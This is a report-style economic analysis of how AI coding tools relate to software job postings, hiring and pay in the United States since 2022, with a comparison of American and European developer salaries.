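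Between 2022 and 2026, job postings generally fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but in the year to May 2026 those occupations generally recovered most. The recovery is hard to reconcile with the view that better AI tools steadily reduce demand for programmers. Elastic demand for software could explain it, if AI agents made new projects affordable. So could the end of over-hiring, or the immediate tax deduction for domestic software development that Congress restored in July 2025.

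Indeed Hiring Lab describes the recovery as concentrated in senior jobs, which made up 71% of the increase in the year to May 2026. But a separate analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that senior jobs already accounted for 69.3% of software postings in early 2026. If both figures define "senior" in the same way, senior postings grew at almost the same rate as all others, so the recovery did little to change their share. Entry-level postings may still have done worse than mid-level ones.

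Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the increase, and some of these were also senior. More than 47% of software postings in April 2026 mentioned AI in the text, according to Fortune (2026). Some of those postings are for specialists who build AI systems, but others may only expect applicants to use a coding tool, so the figure is a poor measure of demand for AI specialists.

More recent data suggest that the recovery has slowed. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) reported in November that engineering openings at more than 9,000 technology companies grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% in the past year, and that there were fewer openings than in March. Demand elsewhere was picking up. Total American job openings reached 7.7 million in October, the most since May 2024, according to Inside INdiana Business' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most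 since 2024* (2026).

Hiring has been weaker than postings. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 at the 2022 peak. Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen by 44% while hiring has fallen by 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers have become harder to find, but the openings are counted worldwide and the hires only in the United States, so companies may instead be adding jobs abroad. Some may also advertise jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

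Pave's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)* (2026), however, found that a fixed set of companies hired 9% more software engineers in 2025 than in 2024. These companies share their staff records with Pave, which supplies pay data. The set leaves out companies that closed, so it may make hiring look stronger than it was. Even at these companies, the share of software engineers in entry-level jobs fell from 22.9% in late 2023 to 16.7% in the third quarter of 2025.

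Demand for junior workers has weakened outside software too. Across all occupations, senior postings have risen by 19.2% since January 2025, while junior and mid-level postings have each fallen by about 4%, according to a report by the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor that Eastmoney's *美国职位发布数量回升 劳动力市场重现活跃迹象* (2026) described in November. Many of these jobs have little exposure to AI, so some of the weakness in junior programming jobs probably has a broader cause than AI.

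### The Texas study

In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, tried to isolate AI's effect on job postings. They used millions of online advertisements for jobs in Texas and scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that people already automate with Claude. They then compared more and less exposed occupations within the same industry, so that a technology-wide slump would not distort the result.

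Within the same industry, job postings for an occupation where AI can automate 15% of the tasks fell relative to postings for one where it can automate 5%. The relative decline was about 5% by the end of 2023 and about 8% by early 2025. The same comparison for the whole country gave similar results.

Existing employers changed their hiring, so new firms that need fewer people cannot be the whole explanation for this pattern. Dodini and Smith followed firms that advertised throughout the period and found that the more exposed ones had cut their postings by 8–9% by early 2026 and had shifted the remaining postings towards jobs that AI is less able to automate. They estimate that AI reduced Texas postings across all occupations by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

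Dodini and Smith call this strong evidence that AI has lowered demand for such work, but their comparison has the same weakness as Crane and Soto's. It accounts for changes that affect an entire industry but not for those that affect exposed occupations within it, such as the tax change or a shift of programming work abroad. Postings in exposed occupations had also begun to fall before ChatGPT was released. The estimates for occupations end in early 2025, just as software postings started to recover, though the figures for existing firms show no reversal a year later.

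### How students have responded

The job market for beginners is weak. Dodini and Smith report that Texas state records suggest AI has affected recent graduates' jobs and earnings and has led some current students to change their studies.

If many students turn away from computer science, the supply of new programmers will shrink after a delay of up to four years, when those students would have graduated. Beginners should then find jobs more easily and starting pay should rise, unless demand for beginners falls just as fast. The number of programmers in their early twenties could keep shrinking even if employers wanted more of them, so the employment of young workers would become a less reliable sign of how AI affects demand.

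## Programmers' pay in the United States since 2022

American programmers' pay has kept rising in dollar terms since 2022. After inflation, though, the typical software developer earned about 3% less in May 2025 than three years earlier, while the very best paid probably earned a good deal more. Employers have also hired fewer beginners, and having fewer low-paid juniors on staff probably accounts for part of the rise in average pay.

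### Rising wages in a shrinking industry

Davis found that average weekly wages in computer systems design, the contracting industry that employs the most coders, rose 16.7% from fall 2022, compared with 7.5% nationwide. Over the same period, the industry's employment fell 5%, while total US employment rose by about 2.5%. Consumer prices rose by roughly 9% in the three years after fall 2022, so on these figures average wages outpaced inflation in the industry but not nationwide.

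Pay that is slow to adjust could explain why wages did not fall while the industry was losing jobs, but not why they grew twice as fast as other workers' wages.

AI exposure does not explain the software contractors' lead well either. In the 10% of industries most exposed to AI, employment fell 1% and wages rose 8.5%, only a percentage point more than the national average. Davis also compared 205 occupations and found no relationship between their AI exposure and wage growth since 2022. If AI had raised pay at software contractors, it should have had a similar effect in other exposed work, so most of the contractors' lead probably has a cause specific to them.

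One possible cause is a change in the mix of jobs. The industry average includes everyone who works for a contractor, from developers to help-desk staff. In May 2025, developers earned $148,100 on average and computer user support specialists $67,330, according to BLS. A contractor's average wage therefore rises when it closes its help desk and keeps its developers, even if no one gets a raise.

### Pay growth and the experience premium

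Exposure has no overall relationship with wage growth, but this could hide the two opposite effects that Davis expects, a loss for beginners and a gain for experienced workers. To look for them, Davis calculated each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn entry-level ones. The median premium is 40%, ranging from below 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket agents to above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts.

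Davis then estimated a regression in which the effect of AI exposure on wage growth depends on the experience premium:

wage growth = α + β · exposure + γ · (exposure × premium)

An increase in exposure of one standard deviation therefore changes wage growth by β + γ · premium. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average occupation and one more exposed than five-sixths of the others.

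In an occupation with no experience premium, one more unit of exposure is associated with wage growth that is 0.28 percentage points slower, and the 90% confidence interval is entirely below zero. The effect is −0.05 points at the median premium of 40%, which is indistinguishable from zero, and +0.2 points at the 90th percentile of the premium. Because the formula is linear, these estimates imply that γ is a little under 0.006 per point of premium, that the effect changes sign at a premium of about 49%, and that the 90th percentile is a premium of about 83%.

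These effects are small, as an extra 0.2 percentage points a year for three years adds about $900 to a salary of $150,000. On most measures, programming's exposure is more than one standard deviation above average, but even three times this effect would leave most of the contractors' nine-point lead unexplained.

Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, compared pay and exposure in a single period and found a similar split. Other things equal, hourly wages were lower in occupations where people have Claude carry out tasks and higher in those where people work through tasks with it. This is weaker evidence about how AI has affected pay, because the same wage differences may have existed before Claude did.

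### How losing juniors raises average pay

If a firm employs 30 junior programmers at $90,000 and 70 senior ones at $160,000, its average salary is $139,000. If ten juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises by 3.9%, to about $144,400, although nobody has had a raise and the firm's total salary bill has fallen by $900,000.

Any change in average pay has two parts. If *s* is a group's share of the staff and *w* its pay, then

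change in average = Σ s · Δw + Σ w · Δs

where the second term uses the new pay levels. The first part is raises, holding the mix of staff constant. The second is the composition effect, and in the invented firm it accounts for the whole increase.

Job losses among juniors could explain about a fifth of the contractors' lead over national wages. Employment in computer systems design fell 5%, and if the invented firm lost five juniors and nobody else, its average pay would rise by 1.9%. To produce the whole lead, the firm would have to lose 20 of its 30 juniors or replace many of them with seniors. Some replacement has probably happened. Pave reported that the entry-level share of software engineers at a fixed set of companies fell from 22.9% to 16.7%, and at the invented firm's salaries that shift alone would raise average pay by 3%.

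A composition effect could also produce part of Davis's result on experience. Losing juniors hardly changes the average wage in an occupation where experienced workers earn no more than juniors. Where experienced workers earn 83% more, a firm with the same mix of 30 juniors to 70 experienced workers raises its average wage by about 1.5% when it loses four juniors. Davis's estimates imply a similar difference in wage growth between the two kinds of occupation, about 1.4% over three years for each standard deviation of exposure. So if one standard deviation more exposure eliminated about four junior jobs per hundred workers, average wages would grow faster in occupations with a high experience premium even if AI had not benefited experienced workers. The composition effect would not explain why exposed occupations with no premium had slower wage growth.

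### Workers who stayed and workers who were hired

Payroll records show what individual workers earn, so they can separate raises from changes in the mix of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the ADP records to track people who stayed with the same employer and, separately, people who had just started a job, within each age band. They adjusted base pay for inflation and compared it, up to June 2026, between occupations with more and less AI exposure.

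Among workers who stayed with their employer, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed occupations, and this difference was not specific to young workers. This counts against the idea that AI has made experienced staff much more valuable to their employers, since experienced staff in exposed jobs should then have received larger raises than those in less exposed jobs. However, looking only at workers who stayed could understate the gains, because the best-placed workers often get raises by moving to another firm.

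Starting pay gives some support to that possibility. For older recruits, it rose modestly faster in exposed occupations than in others. Employers may have competed harder for experienced people, or they may have hired better-qualified ones, as Raymond and Dillon found after firms bought Copilot. Young recruits' starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. This is some evidence against the sticky-pay account, in which starting salaries should weaken first. But an employer that hires half as many graduates may be hiring only the strongest half, whose salaries would keep the average up.

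These comparisons cover all occupations, from accountants to customer service staff. Across exposed occupations in general, young workers' pay did not grow faster than older workers' pay. Among software developers, however, base pay grew somewhat faster for those aged 22 to 25 than for older ones after ChatGPT's release, though the gap had shrunk by the end of the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut back most on lower-paid young engineers, which is another composition effect. A smaller supply of young developers would also raise their pay and reduce the number hired.

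Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022, after capping the highest and lowest 1% of reported wages to limit the effect of outliers. They concluded that the main effect has been on coders' employment rather than their wages. The cap could hide rapid growth at the very top, and a change in who is employed could hide a fall in pay. The payroll results make a large hidden fall in base salaries unlikely, because the pay of workers who stayed in exposed jobs fell behind only slightly.

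These changes may be small because employers are slow to adjust salaries, or because AI has taken over both expert and inexpert tasks, with opposite effects on pay that roughly cancel out, as Autor and Thompson's theory allows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both explanations without choosing between them. Slow adjustment seems to me the weaker explanation for the data as a whole, because three and a half years is a long time for starting salaries to show no sign of adjusting.

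### Bonuses and company shares

The base salaries in the payroll study exclude bonuses, commissions, overtime and company shares. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that these are largest in the high-paid occupations most exposed to AI, so the study could miss large changes in programmers' pay.

Senior engineers at technology companies usually receive much more of their pay in shares than junior engineers do, so cuts to share awards tend to reduce their total compensation by a larger percentage. If an employer halved its share awards, a junior engineer with a salary of $130,000 and $20,000 a year in shares would lose 7% of total compensation, while a staff engineer (a rank above senior) with a salary of $220,000 and $200,000 a year in shares would lose 24%.

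Total compensation can also rise with the share price, without any decision by the employer. Companies typically promise a fixed number of shares, delivered in instalments over about four years. An engineer who joined in early 2023 with an award worth $100,000 a year receives $200,000 a year if the share price doubles. Shares in several of the largest American technology companies rose at least that much after 2022, so some engineers had large pay increases that had little to do with how much employers value programming. Those increases end when the old award runs out, unless the company replaces it with one just as large.

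Figures for total compensation come mostly from private firms, and each covers a different group of engineers. Hoodline (2026) reported that Karat, a company that conducts technical interviews for employers, put median total compensation for San Francisco software engineers at $272,229. That is twice the median in the official survey, but the official figure covers the whole country and measures something close to base pay. A single year's median cannot show whether pay has risen.

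### Official pay figures after inflation

The employer survey is a better source than industry averages for comparing developers' pay over time, because it reports their pay separately from that of other workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put developers' average pay at $132,930 in May 2022, and its *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023) gives the averages for other workers. The percentiles for May 2025 come from officeblues.pages.dev, which republishes the survey. The consumer price index rose by 10.0% between the two dates, and the last column adjusts for that increase.

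| Annual pay | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change | After inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 10th percentile | $71,280 | $82,460 | +15.7% | +5.2% |
| Developers, 25th percentile | $96,790 | $105,210 | +8.7% | −1.2% |
| Developers, median | $127,260 | $135,980 | +6.9% | −2.8% |
| Developers, 75th percentile | $161,480 | $171,980 | +6.5% | −3.2% |
| Developers, 90th percentile | $198,100 | $214,670 | +8.4% | −1.5% |
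| Developers, average | $132,930 | $148,100 | +11.4% | +1.3% |
| All computer and mathematical occupations, average | $108,130 | $120,080 | +11.1% | +1.0% |
| All occupations, average | $61,900 | $69,770 | +12.7% | +2.5% |

Developers' average pay grew slightly less than the average for all workers. Davis's industry figures give the opposite impression, with pay at software contractors growing nine percentage points more than pay nationally. The two sources also give different figures for national wage growth over periods of about three years, 12.7% and 7.5%, so part of the conflict must come from how they measure pay. The occupational figures are better evidence of whether programmers earn more than they did, because they exclude contractors' other staff, such as help desk workers.

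The median developer's real pay fell by 2.8% from 2022 to 2025, with nearly all of the fall coming by May 2024. The median was then $133,080, according to bls-wages.pages.dev's *Software Developers salary*, which was 2.7% below its 2022 level after inflation. Over the next year it almost kept up with prices. AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because pay fell while inflation was high and the coding tools were still weak, and almost stopped falling as the tools improved. However, BLS pools three years of answers, so a fall in pay since coding agents arrived would hardly show yet.

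Pay rose fastest at the bottom of the scale, as it would with a shortage of junior jobs. If employers had cut the lowest-paid 5% of developers in 2022 and changed nobody's salary, the 10th percentile would have risen by about 11% and the median by about 3%, based on interpolation between the published percentiles. This difference of eight percentage points matches the one in the table. Employers may also have raised the pay of their lowest-paid developers, as the payroll figures for young developers suggest, so the change in who was employed is probably only part of the explanation.

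The number of developers also grew by 10% between the two surveys, and some of the newcomers were probably computer programmers with a new job title. Programmers earn less than developers, so they would lower developers' median pay.

Average pay rose by $15,170 and the median by $8,720. Gains at the top account for the difference. As a rough estimate, if pay between the published percentiles changed smoothly, the bottom 90% of developers gained a little over $10,000 each on average, and the top 10% gained around $60,000, or about a quarter of their 2022 pay. A change in reporting could also have affected the average, because BLS receives exact salaries from most employers but sorts the remaining answers into 12 pay bands, the highest of which has no upper limit. Such a large increase in the highest salaries is still striking because the survey excludes share awards.

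### The premium for AI specialists

Those gains may well have gone to people who build AI systems. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) used online US job advertisements to estimate how much more employers offer for AI skills. Before ChatGPT, 1% to 1.5% of advertisements asked for such skills, and the pay premium fluctuated without a clear trend. By the end of 2025, nearly 3.5% asked for them, and the premium had risen to almost 30%. Since both rose, employers' demand for AI skills must have grown faster than the supply of people who have them.

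The 30% figure overstates what an ordinary programmer would gain by learning about AI. It comes from comparing job advertisements in the same industry and state with the same education and experience requirements, but not necessarily for the same occupation. A bank's advertisement for a machine-learning engineer might therefore be compared with its advertisement for a compliance officer, and much of the difference in pay between those jobs would exist without AI.

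The pay premium for AI engineers is smaller when they are compared with other engineers of the same rank. The pay-tracking website Levels.fyi found that staff-level AI engineers earned 18.7% more than other staff-level engineers in the third quarter of 2025, up from 15.8% in 2024, according to AI Tech Connect's *AI Engineer Salaries 2026*. Even this premium partly reflects the employer rather than the skill, because AI specialists cluster at companies that pay all their engineers well.

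*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) isolates the effect of AI skills with an experiment, but it measures interviews, not pay. The researchers generated CVs that differed in whether the applicant had AI skills and who vouched for those skills, then asked recruiters whom they would interview. Recruiters valued the skills most in technical jobs. Among software engineers, applicants with an online AI certificate had the best chances, with an interview probability of up to 72%. AI skills therefore help otherwise identical applicants get interviews, but the experiment does not show that they raise salaries by 20% or 30%.

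Official statistics show little sign of a pay premium for AI work. Computer and information research scientists, the occupation that sounds closest to AI research, earned an average of $155,880 in May 2022 and $153,930 in May 2025, a fall of 10% after inflation. The category has only 37,200 workers and includes people who do no AI work. AI companies may also classify their researchers as developers or data scientists and pay them largely in shares.

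AI specialists could still raise programmers' average pay. If their share of developers grew from 5% to 15% and they earned 19% more than the rest, average pay would rise by 1.9% with no raise for anyone who does ordinary programming. Demand for people who build AI would then partly offset, in the average, any fall in other programmers' pay caused by AI coding tools.

### The San Francisco Bay Area and other cities

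The Bay Area has the largest concentration of AI companies, so any increase in programmers' pay from the AI boom should be clearest there. Pay levels there are far higher than in the country as a whole. In May 2025 the median developer in the San Jose area, at the southern end of the bay, earned $213,110, or 57% more than the national median, according to WageDex's *Software Developers in San Jose-Sunnyvale-Santa Clara*. In San Diego, a large Californian city with a smaller technology industry, the median was $163,270, which WageDex puts at 20% above the national figure.

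Growth is harder to establish. Envoy Global, a company that handles work visas, reported that developers' average pay around Santa Clara, in the same area, rose 13.4% in one year, from $199,805 to $226,512. Its figures come from official wage data that the government uses, after a delay, to set minimum salaries for foreign workers. The higher figure is the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) average for May 2024, $108.90 an hour, multiplied by a standard work year of 2,080 hours. By May 2025 the average had fallen 2.1%, or 4.4% after inflation, to $106.59 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Developers' average pay nationally rose 2.4% over the same year.

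| Average developer pay | San Jose area | United States |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $226,512 | $144,570 |
| May 2025 | $221,707 | $148,100 |
| Change | −2.1% | +2.4% |

Bay Area employers probably did not raise pay by 13% and then cut it. A handful of very large companies employ many of the area's 87,350 developers, and the survey replaces a third of its sample each year, so the average can jump when one of those companies enters or leaves. Over the two years, San Jose pay rose by 11%, or about 5% after inflation. Because the area has only about 5% of the country's developers, this increase added less than 1% to the national average.

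Developers' pay across California rose 2.0%, from $170,910 in May 2024 to $174,410 a year later, according to the sites that republish the survey. That is close to the 2.2% rise in the national median that WageDex reports.

Hoodline attributes San Francisco's high pay to equity-heavy offers and to AI employers bidding up pay for experienced workers. If so, total compensation in the Bay Area may have grown faster than the official figures show.

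Part of any rise in average pay in the West could come from having fewer junior programmers. In the ADP records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell behind employment in the least exposed by 26 percentage points in the West, compared with 14 in the Midwest and 16 in the South. If programmers followed the same pattern, average pay would have risen more in western cities than in the Midwest even if every programmer who kept a job had received the same raise.

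## The pay gap between American and European software engineers

The median software developer earned $133,080 in the United States in May 2024 and about $79,000 in Germany, or 41% less. British pay was lower still. Similar gaps existed years before AI coding tools, and heavier American use of them could raise American pay relative to European pay by only about 3%, even on the most generous estimate. Since 2022 the gap has probably narrowed a little for the typical developer, though the falling dollar makes the narrowing look larger than it is.

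### Official pay figures

Full-time software developers in Germany had median pay of €6,097 a month in 2024, according to heise online's *IT salaries tend to rise moderately*. The figure comes from the German Federal Employment Agency, which takes its pay data from employers' social security reports. The agency counts one-off payments such as Christmas bonuses, so twelve times this amount, €73,164, is a fair estimate of a year's pay.

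The agency ignores pay above a ceiling, which was €7,550 a month in western Germany that year. heise online warns that medians in well-paid occupations could therefore be too low. The developers' median of €6,097 should not be affected, because it is below the ceiling. But the German figures can't show how much the best-paid developers earned.

The most convenient official figure for programmers' pay in Britain comes from the visa rules. An employer that sponsors a foreign programmer must normally pay at least the median for the occupation, taken from the government's Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings. *Immigration Rules Appendix Skilled Occupations* sets this minimum at £54,700 for a 37.5-hour week. It was £49,400 in May 2025, according to the Migration Advisory Committee's *Professionals in IT and engineering (accessible)* (2025), so the newer figure must reflect pay in April 2024 or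 April 2025.

| Country | Median pay in local currency | In dollars at 2024 exchange rates | Compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, developers | $133,080 | $133,080 | – |
| Germany, developers | €73,164 | $79,000 | −41% |
| United Kingdom, programmers and developers | £54,700 | $70,000 | −47% |

The same gap is a larger percentage when measured against European pay. German software engineers earn 41% less than Americans, which means Americans earn 68% more than Germans. Americans earn 90% more than British engineers.

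The three occupations do not match exactly. The British category includes computer programmers, whom American statistics count separately, but there are too few of them in the American employer survey for including them to lower the American median much. The German category excludes specialists in application development, many of whom learned the job through an apprenticeship and whose median pay is €4,449 a month, and web developers, who earn €4,826. Including these two groups would probably widen the gap.

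Comparable figures are harder to find for France, the Netherlands and Poland. Eurostat's earnings survey covers all three, but its standard tables combine software developers with doctors, lawyers and other professionals, and national statistical offices define the occupation differently.

Switzerland may be the exception to low European pay. Relocate.me, a site for people who want to move abroad for technology jobs, lists average pay of €112,500 there and €113,000 in the United States. The figures are this close partly because the site converts the American median for May 2024 at about $1.18 to the euro, when the rate at the time was about $1.08. At the May 2024 rate, the American figure is €123,000, and the Swiss one is 9% lower. Swiss pay is probably close to American pay, but the official Swiss earnings survey would be a better basis for saying how close, because the site mixes figures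 from different kinds of sources.

### What private surveys add

Private surveys cover more countries and sometimes include bonuses and shares, but they disagree about pay levels. For Germany, Relocate.me gives €63,000. The job portal Stepstone puts the median for all IT jobs at €66,750, according to heise online's *Salary Report*, and a small survey by Handpicked Berlin puts software engineers in the capital at €88,000. At 2024 exchange rates, these figures put German pay between 29% and 49% below the American median.

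Recruiters' pay figures can be unreliable. Two rankings of Sweden differ so much that they are unlikely to both be right about the same kind of engineer. The data company TalentUp compared ten European cities with the United States for a 2022 report by the investment firm Atomico, and found that pay in Stockholm came closest to American levels (*Salary differences between the United States and Europe*). Relocate.me ranks Sweden last of the ten countries on its list, at €44,000.

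British back-end developers, who write the parts of a program that users do not see, earn a median of £81,000, according to Stack Overflow figures reported in ITPro's *Software developer salaries are surging in the UK*. That is nearly 50% more than the official median for British programmers, perhaps because people who answer a programming site's questions about pay are more experienced than average or work for better-paying firms. American salaries in the same source are also far above the official American median, often over $189,000, so the relative gap between the two countries looks much the same as in the official data.

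The surveys are better at showing how much pay differs between employers within one country. *The Trimodal Nature of Software Engineering Salaries in the Netherlands and Europe*, from the technology newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, sorts employers into three tiers by the competitors they benchmark pay against. The middle tier, which includes the payments company Adyen and well-funded start-ups, pays senior engineers in the Netherlands €75,000 to €125,000 in total compensation and entry-level engineers €40,000 to €65,000. Big Tech companies, in the top tier, compete for staff across Europe or the world. A Dutch average therefore depends heavily on how many people from each tier answered the survey.

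### From an American salary to a German one

Whether a German developer is 41% worse off than an American one depends on prices, working time, taxes and shares. The following calculation starts with the official median salaries for 2024 and adjusts for each of these in turn, using rounded assumptions for a single person without children.

Purchasing power parity is the exchange rate at which money buys the same amount in two countries. About €0.75 buys in Germany what $1 buys in the United States, so €73,164 is worth about $97,600, and the shortfall drops from 41% to 27%. Estimates of the parity vary with the goods included, and the shortfall would be 21% at €0.70 and 31% at €0.80. National prices are a rough guide for developers, because many of them live in expensive cities such as San Jose and Munich.

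Germans also work less. Suppose the American works 40 hours a week and has 25 days off a year, including public holidays, while the German works 39 hours and has 40 days off. The American then works 1,880 hours a year and the German 1,716. The German earns 20% less per hour worked.

Taxes widen the gap again. In 2024, an unmarried German on this salary kept about 61% of it after income tax and social contributions, which include health insurance. The American kept about 72%, assuming a 4% state income tax, or about 70% after also paying $3,000 in health insurance premiums and medical bills. After all these deductions, the German's hourly pay is 30% lower than the American's.

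The American median leaves out company shares and most bonuses. If these add 10% to the American's pay and the German gets no shares, the shortfall grows to 36%.

| Step | United States | Germany | German shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross pay at the market exchange rate | $133,080 | $79,000 | 41% |
| At purchasing power parity | $133,080 | $97,600 | 27% |
| Per hour worked | $70.80 | $56.80 | 20% |
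| After taxes and health costs | $49.50 | $34.80 | 30% |
| With American shares and bonuses worth 10% of pay | $54.10 | $34.80 | 36% |

Adjusting for prices and working time removes half of the original gap, but accounting for taxes and shares restores most of it. The after-tax rows exaggerate the German's disadvantage, since German taxes also pay for things that many Americans buy themselves, such as university education. The 10% for shares is too high for a developer at an insurance company in Ohio and much too low for a senior engineer at Google. Some Europeans receive shares too, though in the middle Dutch tier only a minority of employers offer meaningful amounts to all their engineers.

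Employer-paid benefits hardly change the comparison. A German employer pays social contributions of about 19% on top of this salary. An American employer's payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement contributions come to roughly 17% for a single employee.

Purchasing power does not matter to an employer choosing where to open an office, because it pays salaries at the market exchange rate. With benefits included, the German developer costs about 40% less per year than the American, and 34% less per hour worked.

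### The gap before AI coding tools

The pay gap existed years before GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021. Business Insider, using data from the job site Hired, reported that engineers with up to three years' experience earned an average of £50,540 ($77,508) in London. Similar engineers earned 10% more in Chicago, 22% more in Washington, 33% more in New York and 46% more in the San Francisco Bay Area. The article is undated, but its exchange rate of about $1.53 to the pound places it before the Brexit referendum of June 2016, after which the pound fell sharply.

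These leads are much smaller than today's 90% gap between the two national medians, but the gap has not necessarily widened by that much. London pays more than the rest of Britain, and Hired's figures cover only juniors. The pound has also lost value. At $1.28 to the pound, the same London salary would have been worth $64,700, and the Bay Area's lead would have been 75% instead of 46%.

In TalentUp's 2022 comparison, Americans in technology jobs earned nearly 40% more than their counterparts in the ten European cities. This is a later baseline, from before large companies could buy Copilot.

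### Why American employers pay more

Higher American pay in general explains only part of the gap. The median American developer earns about 2.1 times as much as the median full-time worker. The ratio is 1.5 in Germany and between 1.4 and 1.5 in Britain, using the ONS median for all full-time employees. If German developers also earned 2.1 times their country's median, their pay would be 17% below the American level instead of 41%. More than half of the gap is therefore specific to software and must have a cause that affects developers more than workers such as nurses or electricians.

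A few very profitable employers can have little direct effect on median pay, though they are the most obvious explanation for the gap. Google or Meta can pay far above the local market because each engineer's work reaches so many customers, but removing the best-paid tenth of American developers would lower the median by only about 5%, based on interpolation between the official percentiles. The gap also exists among the lowest-paid. Herrberg, Bünger and colleagues (2025), in *Was verdienen Softwareentwickler/innen?*, used 6,921 responses to a German pay website and found that developers start on about €4,080 a month for a 38-hour week, before holiday and Christmas bonuses. With a thirteenth month's pay, and scaled up to 40 hours, that is about $63,000 a year at the exchange rate of May 2025, while nine in ten American developers earned more than $82,460.

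Rich employers could still raise everyone's pay indirectly. If Google hires an engineer away from a bank, the bank has to pay more to replace or keep its staff, and some of the increase spreads to firms that compete with the bank. Europeans who work remotely for American companies provide a little evidence that the employer matters as well as the place. Fortune (2024) interviewed a recruiter in Europe, employed by a Chicago technology firm, who expected that moving to a European company would cut her pay by a third to a half. One recruiter is weak evidence about engineers, though, and American firms may choose unusually good people when they hire abroad.

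A larger product market makes a good engineer more valuable because software costs almost nothing to copy. An improvement that raises sales by 0.1% is worth $10 million a year to a company with annual sales of $10 billion, and $100,000 to one with $100 million. American companies start with a home market of over 300 million people who mostly share a language, while European companies face different languages and rules in each country. But German firms with more than 500 employees pay developers only 17% more than those with fewer than 100, according to Herrberg and colleagues, so company size within Germany affects pay much less than whether a developer works in America or Europe.

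Market size also doesn't explain the large pay differences within the United States, where every company can sell to the same customers. Brookings' *The Silicon Valley Wage Premium* describes older official figures in which application developers averaged $131,270 in the San Jose area and $72,000 in Louisville, Kentucky. Brookings found that living costs, education, experience and industry did not fully account for San Jose's lead, and attributed it to developers there having the specific skills that employers value most. Developers may gain those skills by working there, since people learn to run very large systems mainly at companies that have them. This fits the idea that concentrations of successful companies raise pay, and suggests that European and American pay figures are both averages over very different local markets.

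American start-ups raise several times as much venture capital as European ones, and they spend much of it on engineers. But American venture investment roughly halved between 2021 and 2023, while the median developer's pay fell by only about 3% after inflation between 2022 and 2025. This suggests that venture capital does not directly determine pay, though employers' reluctance to cut wages could hide some of the effect. Venture capital probably matters more over decades, by creating companies that later compete for staff.

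Job mobility also affects pay, because competition raises salaries only if engineers can change employers. California courts refuse to enforce non-compete clauses, which ban employees from joining a rival. In Germany, an employer that enforces such a clause must pay the former employee at least half their salary while the ban lasts, which makes it an expensive way to hold down wages. Non-compete rules also cannot explain why Hired found that pay was 33% higher in New York than in London, since New York courts enforce reasonable clauses. German notice periods, often three months, may slow job changes more, but their effect on pay is unclear.

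Collective bargaining does not seem to lower typical pay for German developers. Herrberg and colleagues found that developers at firms with a collective agreement earn about 13% more than equally experienced developers elsewhere, and more often receive holiday and Christmas bonuses. Larger firms are more likely to have agreements and would probably pay more anyway, so the agreements may add less than 13%. They could still limit the highest salaries by tying pay to grades and years of service. This would reduce the average more than the median, but the ceiling in the German pay data makes this impossible to check.

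Industry mix could create a pay gap even for similar work if most European programmers worked for low-margin contractors and most Americans for product companies. IT service firms employ 43% of German IT specialists, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Der Arbeitsmarkt für IKT-Berufe im Kontext der Transformation* (2026). Crane and Soto put the corresponding share of American coders at 33% to about 40%, so the difference is too small to explain much of the pay gap. But these categories are broad, and the German one also includes firms that develop their own software.

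Limits on migration help maintain the gap. If German engineers could move to California without a visa, some might do so for the much higher salary, which would push pay down there and up in Germany. But these limits probably don't explain the whole gap. In the model from earlier in the report, with a demand elasticity of 2 and a supply elasticity of 1, the United States would need nearly five times as many people willing to work as programmers to bring pay down to the German level. Large pay gaps can also persist where workers are mostly free to move. EU citizens can generally take jobs in Switzerland, yet engineers there earn nearly 80% more than those in Germany, according to Relocate.me's figures.

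Britain admits too few foreign programmers for immigration to explain its low pay. New visas each year equal about 2.3% of the country's IT professionals, according to the Migration Advisory Committee. The United States caps most new H-1B visas at 85,000 a year across all occupations. Even if every one went to a programmer or developer, that would equal about 3% of the 2.7 million in the American labour force.

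Migrants' effect on British pay could differ by visa type. IT professionals on the main skilled-worker visa earned £78,400 on average in 2022–23, so they were not a source of cheap labour. About half of IT migrants on the visa for transfers within multinational companies earned close to the legal minimum. The committee could not tell whether employers had raised these salaries to meet the minimum or had used it as a guide to the least they could pay.

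There is no reliable estimate of how much of the gap each of these explanations accounts for. Competition between rich employers in a few places fits the evidence best, because it can explain why developers out-earn other American workers by such an unusual margin and why their pay varies so much between cities. If this is right, market size, venture capital and easy job changes matter mainly because they help such employers grow and force them to compete for staff.

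### Has the gap changed since 2022?

Measuring pay growth in each country's own currency, after inflation, before converting to dollars helps show whether programmers' pay is converging. No official series tracks this growth for the same occupation and years on both continents, so the comparisons below are the closest available.

| Median pay | Period | Growth | Rise in prices | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
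| US developers | May 2022 to May 2025 | +6.9% | 10.0% | −2.8% |
| US developers | May 2024 to May 2025 | +2.2% | 2.4% | −0.2% |
| German IT occupations | 2023 to 2024 | +3.9% | 2.2% | +1.6% |
| UK programmers, if the latest data are from April 2024 | April 2023 to April 2024 | +10.7% | 2.3% | +8.2% |
| UK programmers, if the latest data are from April 2025 | April 2023 to April 2025 | +10.7% | 5.9% | +4.5% |

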